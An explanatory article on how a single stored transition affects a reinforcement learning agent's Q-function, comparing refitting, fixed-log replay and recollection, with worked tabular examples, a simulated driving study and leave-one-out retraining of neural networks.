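# How a single past experience changes a learned Q-function: exact removal and cheaper estimates

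## Q-functions, stored experience and the effect of one transition

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Many agents do this by learning a Q-function, a table or neural network that estimates the reward still to come for each state and action. The agent learns its Q-function from recorded steps, sometimes a million of them. To find out which of those steps a choice depends on, we compare the Q-function with the one the agent would have learned without a given step.

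A transition is the record of a single step, which much of the literature also calls an experience. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, define it as a quadruple (s, a, r, s′) of state, action, reward and next state. Most implementations need a fifth entry, a flag d that equals 1 if the episode ended at this step and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of the task, such as a game or a drive. In *D'BEAST*, a study of a simulated driving agent, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) set the flag to 1 when the car crashes or leaves the road, but leave it at 0 when a drive runs out of time, because the car could have gone on collecting reward.

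### From rewards to Q-values

Agents usually give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. The return is the sum of all discounted rewards from some step onward, and Q(s, a) is the learned estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s.

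The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value, and a trained agent normally takes it. During training, the agent sometimes takes a random action instead, because otherwise it would gather no evidence about the actions it currently rates low.

An agent that has just acted does not yet know the return. Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning a Q-function, gets round this by substituting an estimate for the part of the return that lies in the future. For one transition it forms a target,

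target = r + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′, ·)

where max Q(s′, ·) is the highest Q-value in the next state. If the episode ended, the factor (1 − d) is zero and the target is the reward alone. The difference between the target and the current estimate Q(s, a) is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. In the tabular case, where the Q-function is a table with one entry per state and action, the agent moves the entry part of the way towards the target:

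Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (TD error)

Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best next value is 3 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 3.7 and the TD error is 1.7. With a step size α of 0.5, the update changes the entry to 2.85.

The step size usually shrinks as an entry accumulates updates. Irfan and colleagues set it to n to the power −0.6 at the nth update of an entry, so the first update replaces the initial value with the target, and the tenth moves the entry about a quarter of the way to its target. With a step size of 1/n, the entry would equal the plain average of all the targets it had received.

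Using the Q-function's own estimate inside the target is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step before the episode ends, but it is the main reason the effect of a single transition is hard to work out.

The maximum in the target makes Q-learning estimate the value of acting as well as possible from the next state onward, whatever the agent actually did there. One can instead fix a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, and estimate the return it would earn. The target then contains the Q-value of the action that the policy prescribes in s′, even if another action has a higher value. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) takes this second approach, using fitted Q-evaluation, which fits a Q-function to the targets, recomputes the targets from the fitted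 function and repeats. The same procedure with the maximum in the target is called fitted Q-iteration. Results about one method do not automatically carry over to the other, because under a fixed policy the data can change the Q-values but not which action's value is used in the target.

### The replay buffer and the target network

In its simplest form, Q-learning uses each transition once and discards it. Most modern agents store past transitions in a replay buffer and repeatedly sample from it for their updates. Zhang and Sutton credit the idea to a 1992 paper by Long-Ji Lin. It became standard with the deep Q-network (DQN). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a DQN to play video games from the pixels on the screen. Their agent stored the most recent million frames and drew 32 transitions uniformly at random for each update.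 Random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive steps, and each stored transition can contribute to many updates.

A transition therefore affects the Q-function through many updates, not at a single moment. If an agent with a full buffer of a million transitions draws 32 at every step, it will use each one about 32 times on average before dropping it, at points scattered over a million steps. The first use may come late. According to Zhang and Sutton, an agent that draws one transition per step from a buffer of size m will use a new arrival within k steps with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k. For k = 1,000, this is about 63% with a buffer of a thousand and 0.1% with a buffer of a million. They also found, in a small grid world with a tabular Q-function, that learning slowed as the buffer grew from a hundred transitions to a hundred thousand, which they attribute to this delay.

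When the Q-function is a neural network, an update adjusts the network's weights so that its output for (s, a) moves closer to the target. The same weights also produce the target, so it moves too, and training can oscillate or diverge. Later versions of DQN therefore compute the targets from a second copy of the network, called the target network. This copy stays fixed for a set number of updates and then receives the current weights. A change in one Q-value still affects the targets of other states, but only after the target network receives the new weights.

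### A running example

A problem with one state and four stored transitions illustrates most of what follows. In state s the agent can take action A or B, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent took action A in three of the transitions. In t1 it received no reward and returned to s, in t2 it received a reward of 1 and returned to s, and in t3 it received no reward and the episode ended. It took action B only in t4, where it received a reward of 0.05 and the episode ended.

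Let each Q-value be the average of the targets of that action's transitions, with the targets computed from the same Q-values. For B this is immediate, since t4 does not bootstrap: Q(B) = 0.05. For A, suppose first that A is the greedy action, so that the maximum in the targets of t1 and t2 is Q(A) itself. Then

Q(A) = [0.9 Q(A) + (1 + 0.9 Q(A)) + 0] / 3

Multiplying by 3 and collecting terms gives 1.2 Q(A) = 1, so Q(A) = 1/1.2 ≈ 0.833. This exceeds 0.05, so the supposition holds and the agent picks A. If we instead suppose that B is greedy, the maximum is 0.05 and Q(A) ≈ 0.363, which exceeds 0.05 and contradicts the supposition. The solution is therefore unique.

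| Transition | Action | Reward | What follows | Target | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A | 0 | back to s | 0.750 | −0.083 |
| t2 | A | 1 | back to s | 1.750 | +0.917 |
| t3 | A | 0 | episode ends | 0 | −0.833 |
| t4 | B | 0.05 | episode ends | 0.050 | 0 |

The TD errors of A's three transitions sum to zero because the value is the average of their targets, but none of the three errors is zero. A fitted Q-function can therefore have converged and still have a nonzero TD error on every transition used to fit one of its values.

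An agent can approach the solution by averaging repeatedly, starting from zero, instead of solving the equation directly. The first three passes give 0.333, 0.533 and 0.653, and each pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.6.

### The removal effect

The removal effect of a transition is a quantity learned without that transition minus the same quantity learned with it. For a single Q-value, and a transition t,

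removal effect on Q(s, a) = Q₋ₜ(s, a) − Q(s, a)

where Q₋ₜ is the Q-function learned without t. A positive number means that the transition was holding the value down. Gottesman and colleagues define what they call individual influence with the same order of subtraction. What "learned without" should mean is open to more than one reading, because, as Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, points out, an observation changes both the learner and the data that the learner goes on to collect.

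A single Q-value rarely explains a decision, because the agent compares actions. The action gap is the Q-value of the chosen action minus that of the alternative in the same state. In the running example it is 0.833 − 0.05 = 0.783. The removal effect on the gap is the effect on Q(s, A) minus the effect on Q(s, B), so a transition that raises both Q-values equally does not affect the choice between the actions. B overtakes A only if a removal lowers the gap by more than 0.783.

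Irfan and colleagues explain driving decisions in this way. In one case, their agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on with the throttle open, and the gap in favour of braking was 6.14. In one past transition, driving straight from that state had taken the car off the road. Omitting that transition changed the gap to −1.49, a removal effect of −7.63, and changed the agent's choice.

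The third quantity of interest is the return, which can mean either the estimated return of a policy or the return the agent actually earns when it acts. The estimate comes from the Q-function's values at the states where episodes begin. Gottesman and colleagues call the effect of removing a transition on this estimate the transition's total influence. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) study the return actually earned, and look for stored experiences that make an agent perform worse.

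The estimated return can change without affecting behaviour, if every greedy action stays the same. Even a changed action may not affect the reward earned. In Taxi, a small benchmark in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger, Irfan and colleagues removed all transitions that recorded an illegal pickup or drop-off. The agent then preferred an illegal pickup in one state, but that state was not on its route, so the cab drove exactly as before.

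The effect of adding a transition to the store is the quantity learned with it minus the quantity learned without it. This equals the effect of removing the same transition from the enlarged store, with the sign reversed. Adding a second copy of a stored transition does not necessarily have the opposite effect to deleting the first, because one change enlarges the original store and the other shrinks it.

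### Why bootstrapping spreads a change

In ordinary regression, deleting a data point changes the fit but not the targets of the remaining points. Mnih and colleagues note that the targets in Q-learning depend on the network's weights, whereas those in supervised learning are fixed before training starts.

Suppose t1 in the running example had earned 0.3 instead of nothing. A plain average of A's three rewards would rise by 0.1, but the Q-value rises by 0.25, from 0.833 to 1.3/1.2 = 1.083. The increase is 2.5 times as large because two of A's three transitions, t1 and t2, lead back to s and so bootstrap from the value they help to set. The first 0.1 raises each of their targets by 0.09, which adds 0.06 to the average. That increase raises the targets again and adds 0.036, and so on until the total reaches 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

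With many states, the change travels backwards along the recorded transitions. If the value of s′ rises, so does the target of every transition that ends in s′, provided the change affects the best action there. The states where those transitions began then pass a discounted share of the change to the states before them. A transition can therefore alter a decision in a state that is not part of it. Gottesman and colleagues call this a ripple effect and say it is why influence is much harder to compute here than in one-step prediction, although exact formulas exist for some kinds of Q-function. They describe the ripple as spreading to states that can be reached from the changed one, but in their formulas it spreads to the states that lead there.

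The driving experiments contain direct evidence of this. For each of 46 decisions, Irfan and colleagues found a small group of transitions with recorded hazards. Deleting the group, or cancelling only its penalties, made the agent switch to a specified alternative action. In 15 of the 46 cases, the group was in the state that the alternative led to, so it affected the decision only through that state's value. The search covered only the state of the decision and the states one step after it, so it could not have found causes more than one step ahead.

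Because the target takes a maximum, a change in one reward spreads unevenly to other Q-values. In the running example, B's reward could rise from 0.05 to 0.5 without changing Q(A), because B would still be the worse action and no target would use Q(B). If the reward rose to 1, B would become greedy, the targets of t1 and t2 would use Q(B), and Q(A) would rise to 0.933 even though none of A's transitions had changed. Under the fixed policy "always take A", Q(A) would stay at 0.833 in both cases.

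A transition can affect a Q-function with shared parameters, such as a neural network, in a second way. Removing the transition changes the fitted parameters, and Gottesman and colleagues observe that this shifts value estimates everywhere, including in states with no recorded path to the one where the transition occurred.

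## What it means to remove an experience

There are several ways to produce the Q-function "learned without" a transition. They differ mainly in how they treat the data the agent gathered after that transition. They can give different sizes for the transition's effect, and in some cases opposite signs.

### Refitting, replay and recollection

The simplest method uses only the current replay buffer. We delete the transition, fit a Q-function to the rest, and compare it with a Q-function fitted to the whole buffer. This refit does not depend on the order in which the agent gathered and used its data.

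Fixed-log replay starts from the same initial Q-function and repeats the agent's training updates in order, skipping those that used the removed transition. This requires a record of every update, including the transitions used, their order and the step sizes. We recompute each target because skipping updates may have changed the Q-values in it. The later transitions stay as recorded, even where the retrained agent would have acted differently.

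In recollection, the altered agent chooses its own actions after the removal and collects the later data itself. Those data depend on chance, so the recollection effect is an average over many possible continuations.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) makes a similar distinction between two agents that learn from another agent's data. The "passive" agent samples from the other agent's final buffer, while the "tandem" agent trains on the original batches in their original order. "Leave-one-out retraining" can mean refitting, where the new agent receives the old data, or recollection, where it collects its own.

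A fourth intervention keeps the transition but changes its reward. Irfan and colleagues do this when they replay a driving agent's log without the crash penalty. Changing only the reward separates its effect from the effects of the next state and of whether the episode ended.

These methods can give very different results in the running example. If the agent had used t1 to t4 once each, in that order, starting from zero with a step size of 1/n, it would have ended with Q(A) = 0.333, well below the fitted value of 0.833. The table gives the effect on Q(A) of removing each of A's transitions, and the last column gives the effect of setting the transition's reward to zero instead.

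| Transition | Refit without it | Replay without it | Refit with its reward set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | +0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| t2 | −0.811 | −0.333 | −0.803 |
| t3 | +4.167 | +0.167 | 0 |

Only t3 records that an episode can end after action A. Without it, the remaining data describe a task in which A gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, for a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Refitting reaches that value, but a single pass through the log makes too few updates to reach it. Setting t3's reward to zero changes nothing because it was already zero.

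The recollection effect depends on the environment as well as the four transitions. Suppose that A has the three recorded outcomes with equal probability. An agent restarted from the refit without t3 overrates A, so it keeps taking A. About one time in three the episode ends, and Q(A) falls back towards 0.833. An agent restarted from the refit without t2 values A at 0.0225, below B's 0.05, so it takes B and can rediscover A's reward only through random exploration. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes the same asymmetry, in which an agent corrects an overestimate by acting on it but needs exploration to correct an underestimate.

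### Transitions that have left the buffer

A full buffer overwrites its oldest entries. Mnih and colleagues trained their agents for 10 million frames with a buffer that held one million, so by the end it had overwritten about nine-tenths of the frames. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) describes a buffer of the last million samples as a common choice today.

An overwritten transition still shaped the weights, because the agent trained on it while it was in the buffer. Refitting on the current buffer cannot measure this influence. Deleting a transition that the buffer no longer holds leaves the buffer unchanged, so the removal effect is zero by construction.

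Deleting a transition from the buffer prevents only its future use. In a table with a constant step size of 0.1, each later update of the same entry keeps 90% of the old value, so after 20 updates about 12% of the transition's direct contribution remains. But the entry may never be updated again. In the running example, t4 is the only transition for action B, so if we delete it after training, Q(B) stays at 0.05 however long the agent trains on the other three. A neural network has no such simple rate of decay, because updates for other states change the same weights.

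The transition also affected the targets of other transitions through bootstrapping, and it may have changed the agent's actions and therefore the contents of the current buffer. Fixed-log replay undoes its effect on the weights and the targets, but only collecting the data again undoes its effect on the later data.

### Fixed data and neural networks

Two neural networks trained on the same data can differ far more than removing one transition would change either of them. Ostrovski and colleagues trained two agents with Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on the same batches in the same order but from different random weights. Only one agent acted and filled the replay buffer, and the other generally failed to learn well. After 100 million steps, their greedy policies disagreed in more than 75% of the states the acting agent encountered, averaged over 57 Atari games. Removing a transition and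 retraining from new random weights would therefore mix the effect of the removal with a much larger effect of initialization.

In another experiment, they copied a partly trained agent and continued training the copy on the agent's frozen replay buffer. The copy started with the original's weights, yet its performance collapsed in most of the games shown. Anyone who deletes a transition, continues training on the remaining buffer and compares the result with the original agent could mistake such a collapse for an effect of the deletion. The result should instead be compared with a second network trained in the same way on the same frozen buffer with the transition included.

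The cause appears to be wrong extrapolation to actions that are rare in the data. Bootstrapping contributed less than one might expect, since the passive agent failed in all but the easiest games even when it trained on the acting agent's targets. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when the passive agent gathered 10% to 20% of its training data itself, and closed when it gathered half. It also closed when the passive agent trained only the last, linear layer on features learned by the acting agent. This suggests that refitting on fixed data is safer for Q-functions that are linear in given features than for whole networks.

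### Three choices behind every removal effect

Rege argues that much of the disagreement in this literature is about what to estimate, not how good the estimates are. To fully define a removal effect, we must choose what to remove, what happens to the later data, and which quantity to compare. Gottesman et al. and Hiraoka et al. compare different kinds of return, but Rege classifies both methods as holding the stored data fixed.

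Rege removes a single occurrence, meaning one event at one moment of training. With a replay buffer, the learner uses the same transition in many updates. To apply his definitions, we would have to count the buffer's contents as part of the learner and treat each replay update as a separate event. Removing the transition would then mean cancelling all of its updates.

He gives every update a weight, normally 1. Setting the weight to 0 means that the learner observed the event but did not learn from it. Everything up to and including the event therefore stays as it was, and a car that left the road still left it. Let F be the quantity of interest, computed from the final learner. The two effects are

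replay effect = F(update omitted, same later data) − F(update kept, same later data)

recollection effect = E[F | update omitted] − E[F | update kept]

where E is the average over everything that could happen after the event. Rege calls the second quantity a conditional intervention. Most of his results concern the rate of change of F as the weight increases, which he calls influence. First-order removal effects have the opposite sign.

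For small changes in weight, the recollection influence has two parts. The first is the replay influence averaged over possible futures. The second is a correction that replay leaves out. It is the sum, over futures, of the change in each future's probability times the value of F at the end of that future. The correction is zero if the change in weight does not alter the probability of any future, or if F has the same value at the end of every future.

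Rege proves that an analyst cannot, in general, recover the correction from replays, even one who knows the original probability of every future and the result of replaying every possible log. His proof uses a learner with two rounds. After round one, the learner's state θ is 0 if we keep the update and −1 if we omit it. In round two, the learner observes a 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γθ)) and a 0 otherwise, and F is that observation.

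With the update kept, θ is 0 and the probability of a 1 is one half for every γ. On any fixed log, F is the recorded observation, so the replay effect is always zero. If we omit the update and let round two happen again, the probability of a 1 becomes 0.12 when γ = 2 and 0.88 when γ = −2. The recollection effects are therefore −0.38 and +0.38 respectively, although the replay results are identical. The proof rules out a general formula for computing the recollection effect from replay results, but it does not show how often ordinary agents face environments like these.

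### A bandit with opposite signs

Rege also constructs a bandit in which replay gives the wrong sign. A bandit is a task with one state, where each action, or arm, gives an immediate reward. The learner stores the probability p of choosing arm 1 instead of a Q-function. A reward of 1 from arm 1 adds η/p to the log-odds of p, where η is the step size, and a reward of 1 from arm 0 subtracts η/(1 − p). A reward of 0 leaves p unchanged.

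The learner starts at p = 1/4, chooses arm 1 and receives a reward. With a first step size of (log 3)/4, the log-odds rise from −log 3 to 0, so p becomes 1/2. In the second round, arm 1 always gives a reward. The proof requires arm 0 to give a reward almost always and the second step size to exceed 1, so this example uses a reward probability of 0.99 and a step size of 2. F is the final value of p.

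| Second round | Final p, first update kept | Final p, first update omitted | Probability, kept | Probability, omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arm 1 pays | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| arm 0 pays | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.495 | 0.7425 |
| arm 0 pays nothing | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

Under replay, both averages use the probabilities from the original run. The average final p is 0.502 with the update and 0.512 without it, so the removal effect is +0.010. Under recollection, the learner without the update chooses arm 1 a quarter of the time, and its average final p is 0.268, so the removal effect is −0.234. Rege proves that the signs differ for infinitesimal changes in weight. At these values, the first-order removal effects are +0.018 under replay and −0.246 under recollection.

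The positive replay effect comes from the division by p. A learner at p = 1/4 that chooses arm 1 adds 8 to its log-odds, whereas a learner at p = 1/2 adds only 4, so the learner at 1/4, which skipped the first update, overshoots and finishes higher. Under replay, it makes that choice half the time. Rege's informal explanation describes a poor arm that gives no reward in the first round, but his learner would not update after such a round. In the proof, the first event is a rewarded choice of arm 1.

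The step sizes here are very large. For the same kind of bandit, Rege shows that the gap between the two influences shrinks with the square of the step size when the steps are small and p stays away from 0 and 1. His bound on the gap also grows with the number of rounds, so it doesn't show that the gap is small over a long training run. For 1,000 further rounds with a step size of 0.001 and p between 0.1 and 0.9, it allows a gap of 62.5 when F is the final p, although the replay influence cannot exceed 0.0025. There is some evidence that the gap is small in practice. In short tests of PPO, an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly, *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in later sampling added almost nothing.

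Rege defines a partial recollection in which the change affects the later data for L rounds, after which the data follow their original probabilities. Setting L = 0 gives average replay, and setting L to the number of remaining rounds gives full recollection. The error from stopping early is the sum of the corrections for the omitted rounds.

### When logged data are enough

An analyst can determine the recollection effect from logged data if the learner influences later events only through its actions. This means that, given the action and everything recorded before it, the next state and reward don't depend on the learner's internal state. Most simulated tasks meet this condition, but it fails if a training schedule selects harder tasks as the Q-function improves, using a rule the analyst doesn't know.

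The analyst must also know the update rule and the probability with which the learner takes each action, and be able to compute F from the same data. Finally, the original learner must have been able to produce every future that the altered learner could, a condition called overlap. We can then reweight each original future by the product, over its steps, of the altered learner's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the original learner's.

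A purely greedy agent violates overlap as soon as the removal changes one of its choices. An agent that explores at random satisfies it, but the weights can be extreme. With four actions and a 10% chance of picking one at random, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 0.925 and each other action with probability 0.025. Each time the log records the old greedy action where the altered agent prefers another, the weight is multiplied by 0.027. After three such steps it is about 0.00002. Rege's result also concerns the full distribution of possible futures, and one training run provides a single draw from it.

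Q-learning allows a simpler check, because removing an experience can change the later data only if it changes a greedy action. During a replay, we can compare the altered agent's greedy action with the original agent's at each recorded state. Until the first disagreement, replaying the log gives the same result as collecting the data again with the same random draws. After that, the altered agent might have collected different data from what is in the log.

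### Matching the method to the question

We should hold the later data fixed when explaining why a trained Q-function ranks one action highest, because that ranking came from the data the agent actually used, including transitions it has since overwritten. Fixed-log replay traces the contribution of those data. Refitting answers a narrower question, which is whether the experience now in the buffer supports the ranking. We should change the reward and keep the transition if we want to know whether the agent avoids an action because of a penalty or because the episode ended.

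Recollection is the right method for finding out what the agent would have become without an experience, and it can give a very different answer from replay for the same transition. Suppose a driving agent avoids going straight at a junction because it once left the road there. Without that record, it might go straight, leave the road again and learn to avoid going straight a little later. The recollection effect on its final choice would then be close to zero, even if the recorded crash is the whole reason for its present preference. An engineer needs the recollection effect to judge whether removing such records before the next training run would produce a better driver, while a passenger who asks why the car turned left needs the replay effect.

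## Replaying or retraining without the experience

When the Q-function is a table, we can compute the replay effect exactly. Each update changes one entry by simple arithmetic, so we can repeat a few hundred thousand of them quickly. The same procedure works for a neural network in principle, but it takes much longer and the result is far more sensitive to chance.

### Replaying the log of a Q-table

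Fixed-log replay requires the initial table and an ordered record of every update's transition and step size, but not the targets.

1. Copy the initial table.
2. Read the next update in the log. If it used the removed transition, skip it.
3. Otherwise, compute the target from the recorded reward, next state and flag, using the values now in the replayed table.
4. Move the entry for (s, a) towards that target by the recorded step size.
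5. At the end of the log, subtract the original Q-values from the replayed ones.

It is worth replaying the whole log once before removing anything. The result should match the trained table exactly, and a mismatch means the log is incomplete. Irfan and colleagues report an exact match for their driving agent.

The running example shows why the targets must be recomputed. Suppose the agent had used t2 first, then t1 and t3, starting from zero with a step size of 1/n. The table shows Q(A) during the original run and a replay without t2.

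| Update | Step size | Original target | Original Q(A) | Replayed target | Replayed Q(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | skipped | 0 |
| t1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| t3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.633 | 0 | 0 |

The removal effect of t2 is −0.633. If we had reused t1's original target of 0.9, the replay would have ended at 0.3 and the effect would have been −0.333. The remaining −0.3 comes from t2's influence on t1's target.

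When we skip an update, we also have to choose the step sizes for the later ones. A step size of 1/n depends on how many updates an entry has had, so skipping one lowers the count for all later updates to that entry. Irfan and colleagues keep the logged step sizes, as we did in the earlier replay results for the order t1, t2, t3. In that order, skipping t1 leaves Q(A) at 0.333, so the removal effect is zero. If we recount instead, t2 gets a step size of 1 and t3 a step size of 1/2, and Q(A) ends at 0.5. Keeping the logged sizes cancels only the one update, whereas recounting reproduces what the learner would have done with the shorter log.

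If we keep the logged step sizes but skip the update that would have overwritten an arbitrary initial value, some of that value can also remain. Without t1, a third of the initial value of Q(A) remains at the end, which makes no difference here only because that value was zero.

Initial values affected the agent's behavior in CliffWalking, a small grid task in which the agent has to walk around a cliff. Irfan and colleagues started the table at zero, and training lowered the value of moving right from the start, straight over the edge, to −109.17. When they skipped every recorded fall, that value stayed at zero and the agent kept walking off the cliff until its time ran out. Recounting the step sizes would not have helped, because every attempt at that move ends in a fall, so no updates were left to recount.

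### Removing hazards from a driving agent's log

The main experiment by Irfan and colleagues uses CARLA, a driving simulator. Five times a second, the agent picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It looks up each decision in a table indexed by seven coarse features, such as its speed, its position in the lane and the distance to an object ahead. The reward is the progress in metres minus a small penalty per decision, plus 50 for reaching the goal. Leaving the road subtracts 100 and ends the episode. Minor hazards, such as touching the edge of the lane or passing too close to an object, subtract 1 and do not end the episode.

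The paper calls every transition that recorded such an event a bad experience and compares three tables. FULL is the trained table. SKIP comes from a replay that omits the bad experiences. NEUTRALIZE comes from a replay that keeps them but removes their penalties, so a car that left the road still ends its episode there.

Training had six stages, from a straight road to a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Each stage started from the previous stage's Q-table. The replays changed only the updates of the current stage, which for the full task meant the final 1,200 episodes. The table shows how often each version reached the goal from 40 starting positions that the agent had not trained on.

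| Stage | Share of updates that were bad experiences | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, the agent reached the goal from 33 starts with its bad experiences and from none without them. Removing only the penalties lowered performance as much as removing the whole records, and much more in the loop and pedestrian stages. A record without its penalty still includes credit for the metres the agent covered, so the agent can value a dangerous action more highly than if it had no record of it.

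The collapse on the full task does not prove that the hazards themselves mattered. SKIP omitted 75,614 of 344,627 updates, and many of the agent's choices on this task were close. In drives from a separate set of starts, the median gap between its two best actions was 0.009. Removing as many ordinary updates might also have changed a lot of decisions, but Irfan and colleagues did not run that comparison. NEUTRALIZE partly addresses this objection because it keeps every update and still fails from all 40 starts, but it changes the targets of as many updates as SKIP omits.

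### Explaining one driving decision

The smaller replays are more informative because they change only a few updates. In 143 cases, FULL reached the goal from a test start and SKIP or NEUTRALIZE did not. In 140 of these, at least one of the failing policy's last ten decisions came in a state where FULL would have acted differently. Selecting the last such decision in each case, and counting each combination of stage, state and failing policy only once, left 47 decisions. In each, A is the action FULL prefers and B is the action the failing policy took.

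For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal stops A from being the greedy action. If the failing policy was NEUTRALIZE, they cancelled the group's penalties instead. The candidates were bad experiences in the same state and in the states that A and B lead to. The search succeeded for all 47 decisions, and in 46 the agent switched to B rather than a third action. A single transition was enough for 25 decisions.

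The groups of bad experiences whose removal produces B are small and local. In 29 of the 46 cases, they consist of earlier attempts at B in the same state that ended with the car leaving the road, touching its edge or crossing into the oncoming lane. It was already certain that removing some group would produce B, because removing all the bad experiences turns FULL into SKIP, and SKIP did B.

The choice described earlier, between braking to the left and driving straight with the throttle open, is one of the 47. The transition behind it comes from training episode 435 and lowered the value of driving straight from 41.65 to 32.53.

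| Replay | Action gap | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|
| All updates | 6.14 | left and brake |
| Transition kept, penalty removed | 0.48 | left and brake |
| Transition skipped | −1.49 | straight and throttle |

The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63 difference. The remaining 1.97 is just enough to keep the agent braking. It comes from the transition's ordinary reward and from the end of the episode, which leaves no future reward in the target.

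As a control, Irfan and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere, and the choice never changed. They acknowledge that this is a weak test for a tabular Q-function, because a transition elsewhere can affect the decision only through bootstrapping. They also removed ordinary, unpenalized experiences of B in the same state, which changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions that had any. A decision can therefore also depend on experiences that were not bad.

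A final test checked whether these decisions affect the drive. The failing policy drove up to the decision and then handed control to FULL, which reached the goal in three of nine valid cases. With the explaining transitions removed from its table, it failed in all nine. In the six cases where FULL failed too, the car was one to four steps from leaving the road, too late to recover.

The results come from a single training run per stage. Another run with different random exploration would have produced a different log, and perhaps different explanations. FULL passed through the explained state in only 38 of the 140 cases, so most of the explanations concern situations that the trained agent rarely reached. In four of the decisions, A and B were exactly tied and the order of the actions in the program determined the choice, and in five the agent had never updated the value of A. A very small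 change in the values can reverse such choices, which may be part of the reason the groups are so small.

### Leave-one-out retraining for a neural network

A neural Q-function has no separate entry to correct, so we have to retrain the network. Hiraoka and colleagues give an algorithm for this. For each transition in the buffer, it starts a new Q-function and policy, trains them on the buffer without that transition for as many iterations as the original agent was trained, and subtracts the original agent's performance from the new agent's. Their agents need a separate policy network because they choose among continuous actions, but a DQN needs only the Q-function.

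As written, their algorithm trains the new agent on the final buffer from the beginning, while the original agent trained on a buffer that was still growing. The comparison would include the effect of that difference as well as the effect of the removal. A version for a single transition that avoids this is:

1. Choose the initial weights, the minibatches (the small sets of transitions used for each update) and the updates after which the target network will receive new weights. Record all three.
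2. Train a reference network in this way on the full buffer.
3. Start again from the same weights and go through the same minibatches, leaving out the removed transition wherever it appears.
4. Subtract the reference network's Q-values, or its action gap, from those of the retrained network.
5. Repeat with new initial weights and new minibatches, and average the differences.

If we use the original agent's weights and minibatches, and fill the buffer as it filled in the original run, the third step becomes fixed-log replay for a network. We would also need to log the settings and internal state of the optimizer, the routine that turns errors into weight changes.

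Deleting a transition from the buffer can change which other transitions are sampled, because programs usually draw minibatches as random positions in the buffer. If we delete entry 10, every later entry moves up by one, and the same random positions pick out different transitions. The two networks then train on different data for a reason unrelated to the content of entry 10. It is safer to leave its place empty and drop its term from the update. In a minibatch of 32, we can then divide the sum of the remaining 31 terms by 32 or by 31. Dividing by 32 gives the removed transition a weight of zero and leaves the others unchanged, while dividing by 31 makes each of the others count about 3% more in that update.

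Testing every transition this way is rarely practical because each one requires a complete training run. Hiraoka and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take more than a year of computing for one simulated robot. For a single decision, a handful of runs may be enough if a method that needs less computation has already narrowed down the candidates.

### Chance in the retrained network

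*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists what makes two runs of the same DQN program differ. The initial weights, the minibatches and the agent's exploratory actions are random, and the environment may be too. Many operations on graphics processors (GPUs) also do not give exactly the same result each time unless the programmer switches on a deterministic mode.

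Minibatch sampling, exploration and every other source of random draws each had a separate random number generator with a fixed starting seed. With one shared generator, a single extra draw for exploration would change all the minibatches that follow. Two runs had identical weights at periodic checks, but only on the same hardware and software. The same program produced different learning curves on two machines.

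To see how much each source matters, they trained groups of five agents on the Atari game Breakout, varying one source within each group and holding the others fixed. Varying a single source could change the agents' performance substantially. They attribute this to a cascade, in which a small early difference changes what the agent does, and so what it learns from next. Retraining on a fixed buffer stops that cascade because the agent no longer collects data. That leaves only the initial weights, the minibatches and the GPU to control. These can still affect the result, as the disagreement between Ostrovski and colleagues' two networks showed.

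We can write the problem down exactly. Let Q(ω) be the Q-value learned with random choices ω, and Q₋ₜ(ω) the value learned with the same choices but without transition t. If we retrain once with new random choices ω′, the difference we observe is

Q₋ₜ(ω′) − Q(ω) = [Q₋ₜ(ω′) − Q(ω′)] + [Q(ω′) − Q(ω)]

The first bracket is the removal effect. The second is the difference between two networks trained on identical data, which we would have seen even without removing anything. Retraining once gives us only the sum of the two brackets.

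Suppose that an action gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that removing the transition changes it by 0.05 on average. We would need 800 runs with the transition and 800 separate runs without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the effect. Pairing the runs, so that both members of a pair share all their random choices, removes the part of the difference that comes from making different random choices. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.99, eight pairs would be enough. The correlation could be much lower in practice, because a small change early in training may grow until the two networks have little in common.

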